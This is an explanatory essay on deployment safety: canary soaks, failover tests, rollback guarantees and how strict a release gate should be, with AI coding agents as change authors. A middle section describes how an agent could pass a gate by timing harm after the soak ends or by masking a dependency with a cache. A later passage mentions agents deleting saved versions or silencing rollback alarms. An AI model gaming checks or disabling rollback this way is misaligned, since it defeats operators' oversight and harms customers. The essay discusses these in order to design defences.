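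| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April |

The second change was meant to remove old reasoning once, to save computation. Because of a bug, it removed reasoning again at every later step of the session, so the agent kept losing the reasoning behind its actions. The change passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic's own staff used it without the bug being caught. Tests that start a fresh session for each task can't trigger this bug, and neither can any number of sessions shorter than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

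Anthropic tested the instruction to write less internally for several weeks and found no regression on the evaluations it ran. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. If that means three percentage points, on tasks the model solves about 70% of the time, detecting it with 90% power takes about 4,100 tasks per version. The fault was present from the first message, so strictly it was a small regression rather than a latent one, but users experienced it together with two other changes. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and the combined effect looked like ordinary variation in feedback.

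### Waiting longer, or making the fault appear sooner

A soak period, a fixed wait at one stage of the rollout, is the simplest remedy. It works for faults that depend on elapsed time if it lasts longer than the delay before they appear. Operators can't know every delay, but they can list many of them, such as cache lifetimes, the interval between cleanup tasks and the time until the nightly jobs run. A day-long soak includes the daily peak, and a week-long soak also includes the weekend.

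Longer waits delay urgent changes and hold up other deployments. After the October outages, Microsoft lengthened the waits and added stages, and the time for a configuration change to reach all sites rose from 5–10 minutes to about 45. Other safeguards allowed it to cut this to about 20 minutes by March 2026. A customer who needed a new firewall rule during an attack had to wait for the rule to roll out. KL and colleagues point out that other deployments queue up behind one that is soaking. If the shop releases ten changes a day and each must soak for 24 hours, either ten changes overlap in the canary and their effects become hard to tell apart, or the shop has to release them in batches.

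Operators can avoid some of the delay by leaving the first machines on the new version and monitoring them while the rollout proceeds. If those machines stay a day ahead of the rest, a fault that takes 20 hours to appear will affect them first. Operators get only as much warning as the first machines' lead, which was a few minutes at Front Door.

Synchronous processing removes the delay. Front Door's servers now finish all the work on a configuration, including cleanup, before they report success, and Tiwari and colleagues say that faults from incompatible metadata therefore show within 10 seconds at each stage. Microsoft also added to every server an isolated process called Food Taster, which serves no customers and loads each configuration first. The master process proceeds only if Food Taster succeeds. In a drill in January 2026, engineers injected a faulty configuration, Food Taster crashed,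 and the system stopped the update within about 5 seconds with no effect on customers. Where this approach applies, it is faster and more certain than a soak. But it covers only work that someone has thought to do earlier, and it can't test a change against traffic that hasn't arrived yet.

Fuzzing, which means feeding a program many random or malformed inputs, suits failures caused by rare inputs and some later changes. A fuzzer that blanked out fields in quota policies might well have found Google's defect in seconds. Faults that depend on a sequence of operations are harder to find. If a fault needs one particular series of three operations, each chosen from 50, there are 125,000 series to try, which takes about two minutes at 1,000 a second. With six operations it takes about six months, so the fuzzer needs some guidance about which series to try. It also needs a way to recognise failure,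 which is easy for a crash but not for a wrong price, unless the test includes the correct price.

Front Door's defect also required an upgrade in the middle of the sequence. A new version of the control plane takes two to three weeks to roll out, so old and new versions regularly run side by side, but Microsoft hadn't tested every feature across different versions. It has since extended its tests to cover changes that span versions. If three versions can be live at once, there are six ordered pairs in which one version creates a setting and another modifies it.

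### Uber's failover gate

Operators can also cause the event that triggers a failure. Uber runs its services in two regions, and if one region fails, the other takes over its traffic. When this happens at peak times, Uber shuts down less important services to make room. As Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues explain in *Uber's Failover Architecture* (2026), this is safe only if the critical services can work without them. Suppose a change makes booking a ride fail whenever the service that designs receipts is unavailable. The change does no harm until a failover shuts that service down. Full failovers at peak traffic took up an average of less than 20 hours a year, or about 0.23% of the time, so an ordinary canary would almost never coincide with one.

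Uber therefore simulates the failover in every canary of a critical service. The canary zone receives 2% of the region's traffic. For five minutes, the gate blocks all calls from the new version to the less important services, and it rolls the change back if the application's metrics show a new dependency.

Over 45 days, at about 8,000 deployments a week, the gate found three regressions, or roughly one in 17,000 deployments, with a 95% interval from one in 83,000 to one in 6,000. Bansal and colleagues attribute the low number to static analysis, which examines source code without running it and had already found many unsafe dependencies. Static analysis has an advantage with latent faults because it doesn't depend on exposure. At Uber, it found dependencies on rarely used paths that live traffic monitoring had missed.

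A low number of reported regressions could also mean that the gate missed most of them, and Bansal and colleagues do not publish a count of misses. A real failover in January 2026 provides better evidence. It lasted about 17 hours, and the availability of core trips stayed at 99.97% throughout. However, Uber's end-to-end tests, in which an AI system operates the app while other software blocks services, found 23 further risks that would have affected customers.

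Five minutes is also too short to test some dependencies. If a critical service caches another service's responses for ten minutes, it can pass the test and fail five minutes later. A code path that runs once a night will probably not run during the test.

### An author who knows how long the gate will wait

It isn't clear whether agent-written code has more latent failures than human code. *Will It Survive?* (2026) describes a study by Xia and Miller of code added to 182 repositories. Agent-written lines disappeared at about the same rate as human ones (a hazard ratio of 1.11, not statistically significant) but received more corrective maintenance. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares such studies, whose follow-up ranges from three days to at least five months, and argues that design choices like follow-up length determine their conclusions. The studies all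 track edits to code, not failures in production.

The delay before an accidental fault causes harm is unrelated to the length of the canary. If that delay is equally likely to be anything up to 24 hours, a two-hour canary catches one such fault in twelve. An author who knows the canary lasts two hours can reduce that to zero by delaying the harm until after it ends, and sending more traffic to the canary won't help.

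This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose the gate rejects the shop's price cache because refreshing it slows the database. The agent moves the refresh to 3 a.m., a normal engineering choice, and the next daytime canary passes. If the refresh then blocks the nightly stock update, customers order goods that the shop doesn't have. Similarly, an agent that failed a five-minute dependency test might add a ten-minute cache and pass without removing the dependency.

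Keeping the soak length secret helps only for a while, since an agent can infer it from when the verdicts arrive. The operator can instead draw the length uniformly at random between 2 and 24 hours, for an average of 13. A fixed 13-hour soak always misses a fault that appears after 14 hours, but the random soak catches it 45% of the time. It catches a fault that appears after 20 hours only 18% of the time, and never catches one that takes more than 24 hours to appear. An author who resubmits after a rejection also gets another draw, which may be shorter.

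To save time, the operator can set the sandbox's clock forward by a day, a week or a month while replaying recorded requests, so that nightly jobs run and caches expire within minutes. This exposes code that acts at a certain time, whether or not its author intended it to. It won't expose a memory leak unless the replay also includes as many requests as the program would have handled in that time, and it can't reproduce a policy that nobody has written yet.

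## Limiting and undoing the damage of a bad promotion

Some faults will go undetected in any soak or simulation that an operator can practically run, so the operator also has to limit the harm a promoted fault can do and be able to undo it.

### What determines the damage

For a fault that makes requests fail, the damage is roughly

failures = *s* × *R* × *x* × (*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>undo</sub>)

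Here *s* is the new version's share of the traffic, *R* is the number of requests per minute, and *x* is the excess failure rate, the share of requests that fail because of the change. The two times are the minutes it takes to detect the fault and to undo it.

Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a minute and a change causes an extra 20% of the requests it handles to fail. If the change receives 1% of the traffic and the operator detects and undoes it within 15 minutes, 3,000 requests fail. If it receives all the traffic and the service takes 270 minutes to recover, 5.4 million fail. That is 1,800 times as many, because the change handles 100 times the traffic for 18 times as long.

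A smaller canary reduces only part of this total. Detecting a rise in failures from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 25,650 canary requests and as many baseline requests. Those canary requests include about 26 extra failures, whether they take 26 minutes to collect at 1% of traffic or half a minute at 50%. If removing the change then takes another ten minutes, the 1% canary adds 10 more failures and the 50% canary adds 500. A smaller canary also limits the harm from faults that take the same time to appear regardless of traffic.

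The formula gives every failure the same weight and counts harm only until the old version is restored. But failures such as wrong payments and deleted records are not all equally harmful, and their effects remain after the rollback.

### What a rollback guarantee has to state

An operator who says that a change "can be rolled back" has promised very little. A useful guarantee states four things:

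- What the rollback restores, which may be only the program or may include its settings, its data and the caches it needs to carry a normal load.
- How long it takes at worst, counted until customers have normal service again.
- Which starting states it covers, such as one crashed machine, a whole crashed fleet, or a database that the new version has already written to.
- What evidence supports it, such as the date and result of the last rehearsal from that state.

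The starting state can change the recovery time enormously. Tiwari and colleagues give these figures for Azure Front Door, the network whose outage in October 2025 lasted more than eight hours:

| Starting state | Recovery time |
|---|---|
| A worker process has crashed | Under a second, with no effect on customers |
| The master process has crashed and the server's local cache is intact | About an hour |
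| The master process has crashed and the cache is unusable | About 4.5 hours |

Microsoft then aimed to recover one site or all of them in about ten minutes, even in the worst case, through three changes. First, workers now keep serving customers on the last known good configuration if the master process crashes. Second, a crash no longer discards the cache, and if one customer's saved configuration fails its checks, the server rebuilds only that one. Third, a restarting server initially loads only the customers usually active at its site and loads each of the others when a request for them arrives, so recovery time depends on the number of active customers instead of the total. In March 2026, Tiwari and colleagues expected to complete this last change in April and to cut full recovery from about an hour to under ten minutes.

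With on-demand loading, an unusable configuration for an inactive customer can go unnoticed until that customer's next request. The damage should then stay within a single worker.

Microsoft has also rehearsed these recoveries since late 2025. Engineers crashed master processes in test environments and simulated failures in several regions at once. In February 2026 they simulated a complete loss of Front Door, and critical Azure services switched to their alternatives with no effect on traffic. Rehearsals expose particular defects better than they prove reliability. Ten successes in a row rule out only a failure rate above about 26%, and a test environment may recover more easily than a fleet under full load.

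### Effects that remain after a rollback

Reinstalling the old version doesn't reverse what the new code has already done. paddo lists several changes that can't be undone, and leaked secrets are another example.

| Effect | What reinstalling the old version does | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | Nothing, and the old code may crash without it | Restore a backup and recover whatever customers wrote since |
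| Sent messages | Stops further ones | Send corrections |
| Wrong payments | Stops further ones | Refund them as new transactions |
| Installed mobile apps | Nothing on phones that have already updated | Switch the feature off remotely or publish another version |
| Copies in outside caches | Nothing until the copies expire | Clear each cache |
| Leaked passwords or keys | Stops further leaks | Replace them, though whoever read them may already have used them |

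paddo recommends writing the correcting transaction before anyone needs it. The necessary records must also exist beforehand. If the shop's checkout overcharges people and nobody stored the price that each customer saw, the shop can fix the code in minutes and still not know whom to refund.

### Designing changes that can be undone

Many irreversible changes become reversible if the author splits them up. For databases, paddo's rule is to add the new thing before removing the old one and keep both working for long enough to change one's mind. Suppose an agent wants to store the shop's prices in a new format. It can do this in five releases:

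1. Add an empty column for the new format, which the current code ignores.
2. Write every price in both formats but keep reading the old one.
3. Convert the existing prices and check that the two columns agree.
4. Read the new column, while still writing both.
5. After a waiting period, stop writing the old column and delete it.

Until the fifth and last release, the operator can return to the old code without losing any prices, because the old column is kept up to date. Only the fifth release is irreversible and needs extra protection. The drawbacks are that the change takes five releases instead of one, uses extra storage and leaves a period in which the two columns could be inconsistent.

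A feature flag can undo a change faster than a new deployment can. paddo points out that the flag must exist before an outage, since adding one during the outage requires the deployment that the operator is trying to avoid. Turning the flag off also won't work if the old code path reads a column that the change deleted. A flag therefore needs testing both on and off for as long as anyone relies on it.

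The operator also needs several saved versions, in case the latest one contains the fault, as it did at Front Door. Tiwari and colleagues say that engineers there can now return to any earlier version with one click. If a fault can take a day to appear, at least one saved version must be more than a day old. Going back that far discards a day of legitimate changes, so older versions are a last resort. Microsoft now runs some of its own critical services on a separate fleet whose configuration is a day old, which gives it a day's warning of such faults.

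Finally, a change must not be able to interfere with its own rollback. The agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to delete saved versions, edit the rollback program or silence the alarms that start it. The rollback program also shouldn't depend on the service it has to repair. If engineers log in to the shop's rollout tool through the shop's own login service, a change that breaks logins also locks out the people who could remove it.

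A canary can test part of a rollback. The operator lets the new version write data to a test copy of the database, reinstalls the old version there and checks that it can still read everything. A rehearsal with only the old version's data would not test whether the old version can read what the new one writes.

### Changes built on top of a bad one

A rollback is simplest when nothing else has changed since the promotion. Suppose the shop promotes its faulty price cache. An hour later, another agent uses the cache to calculate delivery charges, and a third agent deletes the old price-lookup function because nothing calls it any more. Removing the cache would now break delivery charges and leave the checkout with no way to find a price.

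The number of later changes depends on the pace of deployment and the time to detection. Intercom's *The safety of speed* (2026) gives an average of 180 deployments per working day, or about 20 an hour. At that pace, about 90 deployments would follow a bad change that went unnoticed for 270 minutes. If each has a 1% chance of depending on the bad change, the chance that none does, and that the change can be removed cleanly, is 0.99<sup>90</sup>, or 40%. At a sixth of that pace, there would be 15 later deployments and the chance would be 86%.

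Intercom argues that speed makes its service safer, because small batches carry less risk than accumulated code. This is right for faults that appear quickly, since an engineer can find and remove one small change more easily than one part of a large release. For faults that take longer to appear, small changes lose much of that advantage as more code comes to depend on them.

The operator could instead return the whole service to the version before the fault. That removes all 90 later deployments, which may include a security fix, and the old code may not be able to read data written since. A new change that repairs the fault avoids both problems, but it takes longer and has to pass the gate during an emergency.

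Two precautions keep changes removable for longer. After each deployment, an automated job can try removing each recent change from the current code and run the tests, so the operator learns at once when a change has become hard to remove. The operator can also stop agents from building on a change, or deleting what it replaced, until it has finished its soak. This restriction slows down agents that need the new code, so it suits risky changes better than routine ones.

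Frequent deployment also makes it harder to know which change to roll back. *Inside Stripe's Engineering Culture* (Gergely, 2024) describes a common problem at the payments company Stripe, in which two changes deployed at nearly the same time interact and cause a failure. Each may have passed its own tests, and rolling back either one could end the failure.

### Automatic rollback at Stripe and Slack

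According to paddo, Stripe deployed its payment APIs 5,978 times in one year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments because they failed checks. Reliability stayed above 99.999%.

In *Highlights from Stripe's annual 2023 letter*, Rao describes a rollout that starts on one production machine and moves through 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of traffic while the system monitors 55,000 metrics. If something looks abnormal, the system withdraws the machines running the new code and sends their traffic to machines still running an older version. This is fast because nobody has to install anything, but it gets harder as the rollout proceeds because the machines on the older version have to absorb more traffic. Each would have to carry a quarter more if the change were withdrawn at 20%, and twice as much at 50%.

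The reliability figure limits how much harm the rolled-back deployments could have done. If traffic is steady, 99.999% reliability allows the equivalent of 5.3 minutes of complete failure a year, or about 0.3 seconds for each of the 1,100 rollbacks. A deployment that broke 20% of requests on 1% of traffic would use up its 0.3 seconds in about 2.4 minutes. So most of the rollbacks must have been very quick, affected very little traffic, or stopped changes that did little harm.

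Many of the 1,100 rollbacks were probably false alarms. If 2% of the deployments were bad and the checks caught 80% of them, only 96 rollbacks were justified. With 55,000 independent metrics, even a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm on each would stop about 5% of sound changes at every stage. But a deployment may bundle many changes, which would make bad deployments more common than bad changes. Stripe has also not published the number of false alarms. The total number of deployments comes to 16 a day, whereas Rao gives about 400 a day for the core API services, so the two counts probably cover different services or years.

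For a payments company, a high rate of false rollbacks may be worth accepting, because each one causes a delay, while a missed fault can stop customers from paying. Gergely adds that automation lets a rollout go more slowly, since no impatient engineer is waiting for it to finish. Stripe also makes it hard to disable health checks or skip them during a deployment.

Slack's *Deploy Safety* describes how the company introduced automatic rollback gradually. Engineers spent one quarter building automatic monitoring for the part of the system that caused the most change-related incidents, and another checking that the alerts matched real harm to customers, while people still rolled back changes by hand. They automated the rollbacks only after that, and many of the automatic rollbacks limited the effect on customers to less than ten minutes. In the example at the start of this section, ten minutes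 at full traffic would still mean 200,000 failed requests.

### When the old version is getting worse

A rollback is only as good as the version it restores. If an old machine-learning model is losing accuracy, going back to it can be worse than keeping a mediocre new one. Sadeghian and colleagues built a framework that chooses between three responses to falling accuracy:

- It retrains the model if a detector reports a change in the data, at least 70% of the recent training examples have known answers, and accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points.
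- It alerts a person and keeps the current model if there are signs of trouble but these conditions don't all hold.
- It rolls back a retrained model that falls too far behind the old one in a canary, does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or receives data that look corrupt.

Sadeghian and colleagues compared this framework with retraining at every alarm, retraining on a schedule and doing nothing. They scored each policy by its correct predictions minus a penalty for its actions. The framework beat all three simpler policies on only four of 13 data streams, and only when the penalty for retraining was large, although they had predicted it would win everywhere. On one of these streams, it won only when the penalty for each retraining equaled between 41 and 1,013 wrong predictions, and on another, between 237 and 961.

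Rollback also performed poorly in the experiment designed to test it. On a stream of about 539,000 flight records with subtly corrupted data, the framework rolled back about nine times per run but made roughly 25,800 fewer correct predictions than a policy that deployed each retrained model immediately. The framework's cautious approach probably contributed to this gap, because it trained its models on fewer examples.

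The nearest case in ordinary software is a security patch, since rolling one back reopens a hole that attackers may already know about.

The framework also adjusts how long retraining stays blocked after a rollback. If corrupt data caused the rollback, retraining may resume once the data have been clean for a while, whereas a simpler policy waits for a fixed time. In all 30 runs of one test, the fixed wait was still blocking retraining when the data really changed, while the adjusted wait had ended in time. Sadeghian and colleagues built that test after their original one showed no benefit, so it shows only that the advantage is possible. A software gate could similarly let the author resubmit the same build after a rollback caused by a broken metrics feed, once the feed recovers, but require a repair if the change itself was at fault.

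### Harm before promotion

A change can also do harm before any gate promotes it if its sandbox connects to live services. Meta's replay platform, described in *FIRE*, is an example. No user sees the results, but some of the new code's calls go to the same services that real users depend on. Using live services makes the test more realistic than simulating them.

In one incident, a change to a ranking service sent data in the wrong shape to a shared prediction service, and the machines that received it couldn't serve anyone until they restarted. The damage formula underestimates this kind of harm, which depends on how many machines the bad requests reach. If each bad request disables one machine, 100 requests can disable 100 machines, even if they make up a millionth of the traffic. Less obviously, replayed requests for an outdated model made it look as if people still used it, which delayed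 its removal.

Meta uses three protections:

- Where it can afford a realistic copy of a service, the platform sends test traffic to the copy.
- Where tests have to share a live service, monitors watch that service and stop an experiment after repeated signs of trouble.
- Where a service runs on scarce hardware, the platform sends all of an experiment's calls to one designated group of machines, so that a crash can't spread across the rest.

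The copies of the ranking service handle billions of replayed requests a day and need less than 1% of the live service's capacity. In 90 days, programs on these copies crashed or stopped abnormally more than 200,000 times without directly affecting production. Many of these were repeats, so there were far fewer separate defects.

Over three months, the monitors cancelled about 5% of one service's experiments. Most cancellations came from a check on the prediction service's health. This check doesn't identify which experiment caused a problem, so one disturbance could stop several harmless experiments. It typically stopped an experiment about a minute after the first sign of trouble, which is too slow if an input disables a machine at once, so the receiving service has to reject such input itself.

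After Meta installed all three protections, faults still occurred during 81 days of follow-up, but the platform recorded no resources lost to the kinds of fault they targeted. There was no control group, so the result can't be used to estimate how much harm the protections prevented.

An agent increases this exposure because it may test dozens of versions before submitting one. Meta ran 25% fewer experiments on proposed changes by skipping those that a change couldn't affect. An operator can also limit how many of each agent's test runs reach live services, just as it might limit submissions to the gate.

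### Setting the gate's strictness

Reversibility should determine how much evidence a gate requires. Let *D* be the damage if a bad change gets through, and let *B* be the cost of holding back a sound one. Promoting is the better choice if

odds that the change is bad < *B* / *D*.

Suppose that holding back a sound change does as much harm as 10,000 failed requests, and that 20 in 1,000 submitted changes are bad (odds of 1 to 49). The last column gives the factor by which the gate must reduce those odds.

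| If the change is bad | Damage in failed requests | Odds must be below | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback takes 10 minutes at full traffic | 200,000 | 1 to 20 | None |
| Recovery takes 270 minutes at full traffic | 5.4 million | 1 to 540 | 11 times |
| It does permanent harm ten times as costly | 54 million | 1 to 5,400 | 110 times |

A gate that stops 80% of bad changes and blocks 1% of sound ones reduces the odds that a promoted change is bad about fivefold, which isn't enough for the second row. The non-inferiority gate from the Microsoft example, which promotes 2.5% of bad builds and 80% of harmless ones, reduces those odds 32-fold. The third row requires a gate that promotes no more than about 0.7% of bad changes while promoting 80% of sound ones. Even in the first row, a canary is worth running because it costs far less than holding the change.

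The operator's tools should decide which row applies, since an author has a reason to call its change reversible if that gets it an easier gate. A change that deletes data, contacts people outside the company, moves money or modifies the rollback program should get the strict gate unless someone shows that it can be undone.

Fast rollback justifies a lenient gate only if something will trigger the rollback. Continued monitoring with more traffic will probably catch a fault that the gate missed by chance. But if no metric measures the harm, an automatic rollback that uses the same metrics as the gate won't trigger.

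Suppose the shop handles 200 orders an hour, and a change that removes the price check overcharges 2% of customers. If complaints reveal the fault after 30 days, the shop has overcharged 2,880 people. Cutting the rollback time from ten minutes to one would have prevented fewer than one of those overcharges on average. Comparing the price each customer saw with the price they paid could have stopped the change in the canary, and an automatic rollback would need the same comparison as its trigger.
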